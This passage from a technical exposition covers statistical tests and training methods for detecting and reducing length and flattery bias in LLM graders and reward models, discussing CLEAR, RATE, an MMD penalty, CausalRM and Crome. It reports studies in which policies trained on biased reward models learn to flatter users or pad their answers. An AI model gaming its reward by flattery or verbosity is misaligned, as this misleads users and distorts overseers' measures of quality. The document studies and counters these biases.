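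The GCM can also miss real dependence because it uses only the average product. Suppose a grader adds a point for every extra 100 words on technical prompts and deducts a point for every extra 100 words on casual ones. With equal numbers of each and similar variation in length, the products cancel, and more data won't help the test detect the dependence. One remedy is to weight the products by prompt type before averaging. But He and colleagues found that choosing the weighting from the data to maximise power can raise the false-rejection rate when the regressions are poor, because it gives more weight to cases where regression errors resemble real dependence.

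### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that no useful test of conditional independence can do without assumptions such as those about the regressions. If a test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the independence fails. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

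A continuous variable can contain information that no finite sample would reveal. In an example from He et al., C is a random number, and two other variables each equal its thirtieth decimal digit plus separate noise. The two variables look strongly dependent on each other and unrelated to C, but they are independent given C because C determines the digit they share. For every conditionally dependent distribution, Shah and Peters construct a conditionally independent one of roughly this kind that the test can't distinguish from it. A test that rejects independence for the first must also reject it for the second, which would be a false rejection.

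Ordinary independence, unlike conditional independence, has a test that controls false rejections whatever the distribution. To test whether length and score are unrelated when nothing is held fixed, we can shuffle the lengths among the responses many times and see how often the shuffled data show an association at least as strong as the one in the real data.

A useful test of conditional independence needs an assumption that rules out some distributions. The GCM assumes that the regressions are accurate, which in effect rules out distributions where important information is hidden in, say, the thirtieth decimal place of a variable. Stronger assumptions allow less flexible tests. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between simple tests that control false rejections well and tests that detect more kinds of dependence but control false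 rejections poorly in finite samples.

The theorem also does not apply when the distribution of one tested variable given the conditioning variables is known. This distribution is rarely known for data about people, but a developer who controls the policy can approximate it by sampling hundreds of extra responses to a prompt and recording their lengths.

### Shuffling within a prompt

The theorem also doesn't apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values, because we can run an ordinary independence test within each value and combine the results. This works for the policy, and for the prompt if each prompt has several responses.

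To test the prediction that score is independent of length given policy and prompt, we measure the association between length and score within each prompt and add up the results. Then we shuffle the lengths among the responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and recompute the total. If the prediction is true, every shuffle is as likely as the real data, so the p-value is the share of arrangements with a total association at least as strong as the real one, in either direction. Suppose one policy writes three responses to each of three prompts, and within every prompt the lengths and scores are evenly spaced and longer responses always score higher. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements, only the real one and its exact reverse have an association this strong, so the p-value is 2/216, or about 0.9%.

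In *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, Thams and Lundborg (2026) apply a test of this form to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. They use 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments to test whether a reply's politeness or length is related to its votes once the comment is fixed. The test is exact if the replies to one comment are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Responses sampled independently from one policy with the same prompt and settings satisfy this by design.

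Regression can provide a similar test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, compares answers to the same question scored by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. In one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher (95% interval 0.53 to 0.64) and a rank 1.31 places better. In a dataset of conversations, the increase in rubric score ranged from 0.68 to 1.23, depending on the number of turns. These estimates are far from zero, so the prediction of conditional independence clearly fails. However, the longer answers may have scored higher because they covered more.

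### When one of the variables is text

The variables tested so far have been numbers. To include a response's content in a test, researchers usually convert the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

Replacing text with an embedding is riskier for the variable a test conditions on than for the variables it tests. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, asked whether language models' summaries of German parliamentary speeches carry information about the speaker's faction and gender beyond what the speech contains. The model sees only the speech, so any extra information must come from the model itself, perhaps because it memorised the speech in training. The researchers found such information in the summaries of both models they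 tested. But their test conditions on an embedding of the speech rather than the speech itself, so it can falsely reject independence if the embedding drops something relevant. Thams and Lundborg point out that embedding a tested variable may reduce the test's power but doesn't make it invalid.

*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* tests the content of a response while holding length and other recorded features fixed, which puts the text on this safer side. This reverses the question about the disputed arrow. A grader that only counted words would satisfy conditional independence, so a developer hopes the test rejects it.

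The GCM would be awkward for this. It would need a separate regression for each of the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. The paper's test, called CLEAR, needs only one regression, which predicts the feedback from the recorded features. It works as follows:

1. Split the responses at random into two halves. On the first half, fit a regression that predicts feedback from the recorded features alone.
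2. On the second half, subtract the predicted feedback from the actual feedback to get a residual $r_i$ for each response.
3. Join each response in the second half to the $k$ others with the most similar embeddings. The default $k$ is the fourth root of the number of responses, rounded up, which gives 7 for 1,700 responses.
4. Multiply the residuals of each joined pair, add up the products, and divide by an estimate of the sum's standard deviation.

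With one term for each joined pair, or edge, the statistic is

$$T = \frac{-2\sum_{\text{edges}} r_i r_j}{2\sqrt{\sum_{\text{edges}} r_i^2 r_j^2}}.$$

If content adds nothing, each residual averages zero whatever the response contains, so the products also average zero. If raters favour certain content, responses with that content will be neighbours and will tend to have positive residuals. The products will be mostly positive and, because of the minus sign, $T$ will be negative. The test also rejects when $T$ is large and positive, which happens if neighbours tend to have opposite residuals.

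Take four responses with residuals 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, and edges that join them in a row.

| Edge | Product of residuals | Square of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |
| 2–3 | −0.06 | 0.0036 |
| 3–4 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Sum | 0.16 | 0.0280 |

The numerator is −2 × 0.16 = −0.32 and the denominator is 2 × √0.028 ≈ 0.335, so $T$ ≈ −0.96. Under the normal distribution, the two-sided p-value is about 0.34, which is no evidence that content matters. Four responses are also far too few for the normal approximation. If the same pattern appeared in ten separate groups of four, the sum of products would grow tenfold but its standard deviation would grow only by a factor of √10, so $T$ would be about −3.0 and the p-value about 0.0025.

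When the data are split, only half of the responses contribute to the statistic. A cross-fitted version of CLEAR repeats the calculation with the halves swapped and combines the two sums, so every response contributes. In one simulation with 500 observations, cross-fitting raised the power from 46.4% to 65.8%.

Shah and Peters's theorem still applies to CLEAR, which assumes that the regression on the recorded features is accurate enough. If the regression fits the effect of length badly, the residuals still contain some of that effect. Responses with similar content often have similar lengths, so their residuals would also be similar, and the test could reject conditional independence even though content adds nothing.

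### How often the tests reject falsely

The paper's simulations check this on data where the independence is true. They cover four settings, each with 500 or 1,000 observations, and use 500 simulated datasets for each combination of setting and sample size. They compare the paper's test with existing tests of the same hypothesis, all at a 5% significance level.

| Test | How it uses the content | False rejections |
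|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, single split | compares neighbours' residuals | 4.4–6.8% |
| CLEAR, cross-fitted | the same, with the halves swapped | 5.4–7.8% |
| PCM | learns a summary of the content that predicts what the features miss | 3.8–9.0% |
| PCM, repeated splits | the same, over many splits | 0–0.2% |
| pMIT | predicts the residuals from content and features | 3.2–6.4% |
| three variants of pMIT | the same, with extra terms or repeated splits | 5.2–95.6% |
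| VIM | compares predictions with and without the content | 0.4–15.4% |

The worst figures come from a setting where feedback depends exponentially on the features, which is hard to fit. CLEAR does well there, although all eight rates for the cross-fitted version are above 5%, which suggests that this version rejects slightly too often.

In a more relevant check on real text, the researchers kept the embeddings and features from two of their applications and simulated feedback that depended only on the features. VIM and the pMIT tests wrongly rejected conditional independence in up to 81% of these datasets, while CLEAR did so in 4.8% to 6.0%. A developer using one of the worst-performing tests could easily have concluded that a grader that only counts words responds to content.

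CLEAR also had more power against nonlinear relationships. With 1,000 observations, the cross-fitted version detected two kinds of nonlinear signal 96.4% and 98.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% and 28.0% for the strongest competing test. That test did better on a linear signal, detecting it 99.6% of the time, but it also rejected 11.4% of the time when there was no signal. CLEAR's developers designed these simulations, so an independent comparison would be useful.

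### Three applications

The paper then applies the tests to real feedback.

- OpenAssistant is a collection of assistant replies that volunteers wrote and rated. The feedback is a quality score between 0 and 1. The recorded features are the word and character counts of prompt and reply and the number of ratings.
- PRM800K contains people's judgements of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The feedback is whether an annotator found an error. The features include length, number of steps, subject and difficulty.
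- Chatbot Arena collects pairs of responses to the same prompt. The feedback is which response an LLM judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, preferred. The features are the lengths of the prompt and both responses, and the models that wrote them.

| Application | Sample size | CLEAR, cross-fitted | CLEAR, single split | PCM | PCM, repeated splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 3,400 replies | 0.0020 | 0.0356 | 0.0771 | 0.0934 |
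| PRM800K | 1,000 solutions | 0.0681 | 0.2921 | 0.2911 | 0.2359 |
| Chatbot Arena | 3,000 pairs | 0.0008 | 0.0256 | 0.2093 | 0.1892 |

The entries are p-values. Because the result depends on how the data are split, the researchers ran each test 200 times and reported twice the median p-value. This rule controls the false-rejection rate even though the runs share the same data, but it is strict. Cross-fitted CLEAR gave a p-value below 0.05 in 117 of the 200 runs on PRM800K, but the overall result isn't significant because the doubled median is 0.0681. Its p-value was below 0.05 in 196 runs on OpenAssistant and in all 200 on Chatbot Arena.

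So content predicts both the volunteers' ratings and Mistral's preferences, even after accounting for length and the other recorded features. The evidence that it predicts the mathematical error labels is suggestive at best. The smaller sample may explain this, or the embedding may represent mathematical mistakes poorly, since a correct proof and one with a sign error look much alike.

### What a rejection means

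A rejection on OpenAssistant shows that ratings vary with content, but not that the relevant content is quality. An embedding also captures topic, tone and style, and the recorded features include none of these. If volunteers rate replies about cooking more generously than replies about tax law, cooking replies will be neighbours in the embedding space with positive residuals, and CLEAR will reject. It would also reject for a judge that rewarded flattery, if flattering responses have similar embeddings.

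A rejection also doesn't show that the grader ignores length. If a grader adds one point for accuracy and one for every 100 words, the test would reject conditional independence because of the accuracy point, whether or not the grader also rewarded length. In the running graph, CLEAR can provide evidence against the theory that the score depends only on length, but it can't settle whether the disputed arrow from L to S exists. The p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect either, and with enough responses, even a trivial influence of content will produce a tiny p-value.

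Failing to reject is also weaker than it looks, because the hypothesis that CLEAR tests is only about averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{feedback} \mid \text{content, features}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{feedback} \mid \text{features}].$$

This is *mean independence*, which is weaker than full conditional independence. Suppose a judge gives every email a 5, and gives poems of the same length a 1 or a 9 with equal probability. The score depends on content, because only the poems' scores vary. But the average is 5 for both, so the equation holds and CLEAR doesn't detect the dependence.

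This gap disappears when the feedback has only two values, because the average of a yes-or-no variable is the probability of a yes, which determines its whole distribution. The tests on PRM800K and Chatbot Arena therefore check full conditional independence, but the test on OpenAssistant's scores does not.

CLEAR can also miss an effect on the average score if the effect's direction depends on the recorded features. For example, a judge might add a point for formal language in long responses and deduct a point for it in short ones. CLEAR treats formal responses as neighbours whatever their length. The long ones have residuals of +1 and the short ones −1, so the product for each edge is +1 if it joins two long or two short responses, and −1 if it joins a long one and a short one. If half of the edges join responses of different lengths, the products cancel. The GCM similarly misses length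 effects that reverse between prompts. The paper suggests joining responses that are similar in both content and features, so that most edges would join responses of similar length, but it leaves open how to weigh the two kinds of similarity.

### Several responses to one prompt

The usual formulas for these tests assume that the responses are independent. But holding the prompt fixed requires several responses per prompt, and these tend to resemble each other because they share a topic, a difficulty, and often a rater. The tenth response to a prompt therefore adds less information than the first response to a new one.

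The standard correction is the *design effect*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety benchmarks whose prompts come in families. If there are $m$ responses per group, and the quantity being averaged has a correlation of $\rho$ between two responses in the same group, then $n$ responses are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 3,000 responses in groups of 10, with a within-group correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so they count as about 811. A naive analysis would underestimate the standard error by a factor of √3.7, or 1.9. A test statistic of 3.0, which looks like a p-value of 0.003, should have been about 1.56, with a p-value of 0.12.

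Sampling more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. With 300 prompts and 100 responses to each, the 30,000 responses count as about 977 independent ones. The original 3,000 responses would count as 1,875 if they were spread over 1,000 prompts, with three responses to each.

The loss can be just as large in real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares naive standard errors with *clustered* ones, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. The correction depends on the data, so a developer has to estimate it rather than assume a typical value.

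A test of length within prompts is less limited than the figure of 811 suggests, because comparing responses to the same prompt removes whatever raises or lowers all of their scores together. But the relation between length and score may differ from prompt to prompt, so it still makes sense to group by prompt when computing the uncertainty, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does.

CLEAR is more vulnerable to dependence between responses to the same prompt, because it looks for similar residuals among similar responses, and the responses to one prompt are similar. If one person rates all ten responses to each prompt, and some people are stricter than others, the residuals within a prompt will be correlated even if nobody pays attention to content. With normally distributed residuals and a correlation of 0.3, 100 separate edges between such responses would be enough to give a $T$ of about −2.8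 and a p-value of about 0.006. The paper avoids this by keeping one reply to each distinct prompt in OpenAssistant, one solution to each problem in PRM800K, and pairs with distinct prompts in Chatbot Arena. A developer with ten responses per prompt would have to discard nine of them or change the test.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. It warns that when the groups are 11 to 20 language models, tests at a nominal 5% level falsely reject the null hypothesis 8% to 12% of the time. Most audits have hundreds of prompts, so grouping by prompt is usually safe. But a developer who wants to generalise to new policies has to treat the policies as the groups, and few audits include 50 policies.

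## Testing whether a reward depends on length or flattery

A conditional independence test describes responses that a developer already has, but the disputed arrow is about whether a response would have scored higher if it had been longer, or had opened with a compliment, and had otherwise been the same. If changing one of these attributes would not have raised the score of any response, the grader is *counterfactually invariant* to that attribute.

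Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the formal definition. Let $T(z)$ be the text as it would have been if the attribute $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had changed. A score function $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(T(z)) = f(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

The definition formalizes what testers check in a stress test. For example, they might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that a program's sentiment estimate stays the same. Swapping one word is easy, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response of length 50 that would otherwise have existed. Because usually only one version of a response exists, Veitch and colleagues ask what pattern an invariant grader would produce in ordinary data.

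### Independent outright, or only given the label

An invariant score can depend only on the content, meaning the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect. Whether content is related to the attribute in a dataset depends on where the labels came from. People may label a text after reading it, or write a text to fit a label they have already chosen. The label and the attribute may also share a common cause (confounding), or the dataset may include only certain combinations of them (selection).

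Veitch and colleagues prove what an invariant score must satisfy in three cases.

| How text and label are related | Further conditions | What an invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| the label affects the text | none | independent of the attribute given the label |
| the text affects the label | no selection; confounding allowed | independent of the attribute outright |
| the text affects the label | no confounding; selection allowed; purely spurious association | independent of the attribute given the label |

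An association is *purely spurious* if, once we know the content and the attribute, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label. In an example from Veitch and colleagues that would violate this condition, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful.

The label can affect the text when, for example, a developer asks a model to write equal numbers of correct and deliberately wrong answers. Suppose flattery appears in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and a fair grader gives every correct answer 8 and every wrong one 4. Flattering answers then average 7.2 and plain ones 4.8, although the grader ignores flattery. The difference disappears among correct answers alone and among wrong answers alone, so the developer should hold the label fixed when testing whether flattery affects the score.

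Now suppose people label finished responses, and a chatbot has a warmer style in one country, where raters also happen to be more lenient. In both countries, responses have a quality of 4, 6 or 8 equally often. The lenient raters approve 6 and 8, while the strict raters approve only 8. If all the flattering responses come from the lenient country and all the plain ones from the strict country, a grader whose score equals quality gives both kinds the same average, 6. Holding the label fixed would be a mistake here. Among approved responses, the flattering ones average 7 and the plain ones 8, so a fair grader would seem to penalize flattery. The label is a collider between content and country, and conditioning on it creates the association between flattery and lower scores.

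The advice about holding the label fixed reverses again when the data have been filtered. For example, a dataset might start with 100 responses for each combination of flattering or plain and approved or disapproved, where approved responses have a quality of 8 and disapproved ones 4. A cleaning script then deletes 75 of the 100 flattering, disapproved responses. The remaining flattering responses average 7.2 in quality and the plain ones 6, but the difference disappears when comparing responses with the same approval label.

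Preference data often involves both confounding and selection, because raters differ and developers filter what they collect. When both are present, none of the three cases applies, so the theorem doesn't provide a test.

Choosing the wrong condition can make a model more sensitive to the attribute it should ignore. Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing", a case where the label affects the text. They wanted the prediction to ignore sentiment, and tested this by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Training the classifier to make its predictions independent of sentiment overall made it more sensitive to the swaps, while training for independence given the label made it less sensitive.

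### A training penalty for length and flattery

A developer can use these conditions during training as well as for testing. Wang and colleagues add a penalty that grows when the distribution of scores differs between short and long responses. They measure the difference by the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For two distributions of scores $P_1$ and $P_2$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_1,P_2) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_1}[g(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_2}[g(s)]\Big)^2,$$

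where $\mathcal{G}$ is a large family of smooth functions. The MMD is the biggest gap in averages that any function in the family can find. Suppose every short response scores 5, while half of the long ones score 3 and half score 7. The average score is the same, but the average squared distance from 5 is 0 for short responses and 4 for long ones, so a rich enough family detects the difference.

Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $M$ bins by length and compare every pair of bins. The training objective becomes

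$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This unconditional version pushes the scores towards outright independence. A conditional version computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected responses, which pushes towards independence given the label.

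Their flattery experiment used questions in which the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on these pairs, used each to train a policy, and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. They then measured the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

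| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.67% |
| unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| conditional penalty | 19.78% |

How the researchers built the data may explain why the conditional version did better. The label determined how likely a response was to get the phrase, as in the example of deliberately wrong answers. A fair reward model would score responses with the phrase higher on average, because 80% of them were chosen. The unconditional penalty discourages that difference, so it works against accuracy as well as bias.

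The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase, and one with 49 is treated the same as one with none. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, 92.67% would correspond to 99.8% of individual responses and 19.78% to 96.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the share of responses with the phrase probably fell by more than this, but we can't calculate how much more from the reported figure. The user's suggestion in these prompts is also the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but it doesn't show whether the policy will contradict a user who is wrong.

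The researchers also tested the penalty on sentiment classification. They filtered three sets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and then measured how far the trained policy leaned towards one sentiment when the concept appeared. The table averages the results over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias. The accuracy figures are for reviews that mention the concept.

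| Dataset | Reward model | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | ordinary | 18.2 | 73.9% |
| | unconditional penalty | 11.7 | 88.0% |
| | conditional penalty | 6.2 | 57.6% |
| Yelp | ordinary | 13.9 | 70.1% |
| | unconditional penalty | 3.8 | 97.7% |
| | conditional penalty | 0.6 | 98.6% |
| Amazon shoes | ordinary | 9.9 | 67.0% |
| | unconditional penalty | 2.3 | 65.3% |
| | conditional penalty | 1.8 | 82.4% |

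On IMDB the conditional penalty reduced the bias most, but accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. Low bias is of little use when accuracy is this poor, because a classifier that guessed at random would have no bias. It isn't clear why accuracy fell, but a training problem is more likely than a real conflict between fairness and accuracy. Each review appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, so a perfect reward model would satisfy both versions of the condition. The gains on the other two datasets are also consistent with a training problem.

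Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt and ranked them with reward models trained at different penalty strengths. As expected, stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. Policies trained with either version of the penalty also did better against their starting model than policies trained on an ordinary reward model with an explicit deduction for length. These results don't show whether the reward models had stopped using length or had started to penalize it.

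### Why independence isn't enough

A grader can satisfy the independence condition and still reward length. Suppose that a policy rambles when it doesn't know the answer, so its longer responses are worse. Measuring every variable from its average, let

$$Q = -0.4L + e, \qquad S = Q + 0.4L,$$

where $e$ is noise unrelated to length. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $S = e$. The score is independent of length, and the penalty is zero. But if someone pads a response by one unit of length and leaves its quality alone, the score rises by 0.4. The bonus for length exactly hides the lower quality of long responses. (This is a violation of faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel.)

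Training with the penalty could even produce this grader. On the same data, a fair grader with $S = Q$ scores longer responses lower, so it incurs a penalty. Adding the bonus of 0.4 per unit removes the penalty but reduces agreement with the labels. If $\lambda$ is large enough, training will favour the grader with the disputed arrow over the one without it.

Veitch and colleagues stress that their condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and they give further reasons. One is that independence concerns only the distribution of scores, while invariance requires each response to keep its score. Suppose adding a compliment raises one response's score from 5 to 7 and lowers another's from 7 to 5. The dataset has one 5 and one 7 with or without the compliments, so the distributions match even though both scores changed. Another reason is that the data may lack some values of the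 attribute. If no training response is longer than 600 words, the penalty doesn't limit how the grader scores a response of 2,000 words, and a policy in training may well produce responses that long.

### Why a fair grader can fail

The opposite error, in which a fair grader fails the test, is at least as likely in practice. When good answers really are longer, as in the running graph, even a fair grader's scores correlate with length.

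The theorem assumes that the content is unrelated to the attribute except through the label and the selection of the data, so it doesn't cover this situation. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and say that when content and attribute have a common cause, their procedure discards more information than necessary.

Suppose quality is $Q = 0.5L + e$, where $L$ is length, because fuller answers are both better and longer. A grader could make its scores independent of length by using $S = Q - 0.5L$. These scores pass the independence test, but if two answers have the same quality and one is two units longer, the longer one scores one point less. The penalty has added an arrow from length to score that wasn't there before. Newer reward models that give lower scores to wordy correct answers have the same fault, whatever the cause.

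Holding the label fixed only partly solves this because labels are noisy. Among the chosen responses, the longer ones will still tend to be better. If the label equals quality plus an error, and both quality and the error have variance 1, holding the label fixed removes half of the covariance between quality and length, so the fair grader still fails the test, but by a smaller margin.

### Reward models that separate causal from spurious features

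The MMD penalty also requires the developer to name the attribute in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers and computes the score from the whole list. Their model, CausalRM, compresses the list into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone.

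Training combines several goals:

- The causal part should predict people's preferences while retaining as little other information as possible.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original list, so information that the causal part drops has to go into the other part.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to work out the preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part so that the adversary fails.

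On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues grouped the chosen responses by length and averaged the scores in each group. The group averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. This is an independence check, so it has the weaknesses already described.

A more direct experiment used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers added it to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in training. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with a model trained on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, falling to 59.2%. CausalRM lost 1.7 points and reached 70.6%. On four other datasets the average losses were 5.8 and 1.1 points. (The researchers call the phrase sycophantic, though it contains no flattery or agreement.)

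These results are encouraging, but the training goals don't guarantee them. The adversary removes from the non-causal part whatever predicts preferences. If raters liked long answers for their length, then length predicts their preferences, so the adversary pushes it into the part that determines the score. The requirement to keep little information might counteract this, but nothing in the objective identifies length as spurious. Liu and colleagues' result about perfectly correlated features also applies here, since no network design can recover a distinction that the labels don't contain.

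### Rewriting the response twice

A direct way to test whether a reward depends on flattery is to change the flattery in a response and compare the scores. If a language model can rewrite the response so that only the flattery differs, a developer can score both versions and subtract, without measuring quality, because it is the same in both.

It is difficult to rewrite a text so that only one attribute changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of changing the attribute and correcting the typos.

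Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. For a flattering response, the procedure is:

1. Ask a language model to remove the flattery and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to put flattery back into the result.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the plain one from the score of the flattering one.

For a plain response, the model adds flattery and then removes it from the result. The developer again subtracts the plain rewrite's score from the flattering rewrite's score, and does not use the original response's score.

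Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for flattery and takes off 1 for typos, and that a flattering response with typos scores 5.5.

| Version | Flattery | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | yes | yes | 5.5 |
| rewrite | no | no | 6.0 |
| rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | 6.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5, so the reward model appears to penalize flattery. Comparing the two rewrites gives 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5, which is the true effect. For plain originals with typos, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives 1.5, which is too high. The two errors would cancel in an average over equal numbers of each kind of response, but few datasets have that balance.

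The average change in reward across flattering responses measures the effect of removing flattery, while the average across plain responses measures the effect of adding it. Reber and colleagues recommend deciding which effect matters, since the two can differ substantially. A developer worried that a policy will learn to flatter would want the effect of adding flattery.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives correct averages in large samples under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must be the same whether or not the attribute is present. They describe these as sufficient conditions, meant to show that the approach can work.

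Typo corrections plausibly meet the requirement about direction, but changes in length often won't. Adding a compliment lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, so the flattering version is longer in every comparison. If it is 20 words longer and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word, RATE's estimate of the effect of flattery will be 0.2 points even if the reward model doesn't respond to flattery at all. A developer could ask for versions of equal length, but the rewriter would then have to cut something else.

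The problem is worse when the attribute being tested is length, because asking for a longer version can add content as well as words, as it did in the clinical benchmark. These content changes go in the same direction as the change in length, so they don't cancel out, and the estimate mixes the effect of length with the effect of content.

Reber and colleagues suggest detecting side effects by comparing the scores of the original responses with the scores of their double rewrites. If rewriting changed only the target attribute, undoing the change should restore the original distribution of scores. They tested this by rewriting responses from a public preference dataset to change the sentiment and then rewriting them again to change it back. The distribution shifted, so the rewrites had changed something besides sentiment. But the check can miss the side effects that RATE doesn't cancel. For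 example, words that the first rewrite adds and the second removes don't affect the final length.

RATE also reports an average effect, whereas invariance must hold for every response. Like the GCM, RATE can therefore miss effects that reverse between kinds of prompt. Reporting the effect separately for each kind would reveal them, if each has enough prompts to average out the random variation between rewrites.

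### Counting reversed preferences

When a reward model ranks responses, it often matters whether changing their length reverses the ranking. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, count such reversals. They had GPT-4o-mini make responses longer or shorter without changing their meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition, and checked whether the reward model still preferred the same side of each pair. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons reversed, and found 23,651 such pairs out of 49,861 (47.43%).

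That share applies to pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, not to preference data in general. The researchers selected these pairs because length might explain the preference. Reversals can also have other causes. If a reward model gives two responses nearly equal scores, almost any rewording may change their order. Rewording responses without changing their length would show how many reversals to expect from rewording alone.

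Much depends on whether the rewrites preserved the meaning. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to check this, and it rejected well under 1% of about 474,000 rewrites. Either GPT-4o-mini is very reliable at this task or the classifier is lenient, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate.

The researchers also retrained their reward model on the reversed pairs, together with pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. They tested the original and retrained models on conversations in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original model agreed with people on 24.9% of these, far below chance, and the retrained one on 49.3%. Retraining removed a strong preference for length, but the retrained model did no better than chance on these pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was also close to chance, at 50.6%.

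The retrained reward model was still useful for training a policy. After adjusting for answer length, the resulting policy won 37.2% of its comparisons with a larger model, against 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward model. The new policy's responses had an average length of 1,118 instead of 2,048. The retrained reward model must have kept some information about quality, even if its accuracy on pairs barely reflects this.

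### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

Changing the length of answers requires a developer to know that length is the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method, Crome, that changes their quality instead. For each prompt, a language model lists the criteria a good answer should meet, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one criterion. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better one labeled as preferred.

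Crome also includes pairs of answers that should tie. It makes them by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question. In an example from the paper, two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about serial cables. Neither summary answers that question, but they still differ in length, style and format. Training the reward model to give them equal scores discourages it from rewarding those differences, without anyone having to list them.

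If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction.

The paper compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with Liu and colleagues' method, which mixes in responses from other prompts. All three train on the same preference data, but Crome and the Liu method also add pairs of their own. One test uses only RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one.

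| Reward model | RewardBench average | Correct response at least 100 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 81.2% | 63.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 82.5% | 67.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 83.2% |

Crome's lead is much larger on pairs where the correct answer is the shorter one, as one would expect if it relies less on length. These pairs may be harder for other reasons too, but that would affect all three models. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 changes that preserve the meaning of a response, such as paraphrasing. However, its accuracy fell by about 31% on a change that appends code, so the training didn't make it ignore every irrelevant change.

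Policies trained with the reward models also wrote long responses, averaging 3,445 characters with Crome and 3,572 with the ordinary reward model. The long responses may deserve their scores, since Crome's policy also had a higher win rate in a comparison that adjusts for length (59.9% against 52.4%).

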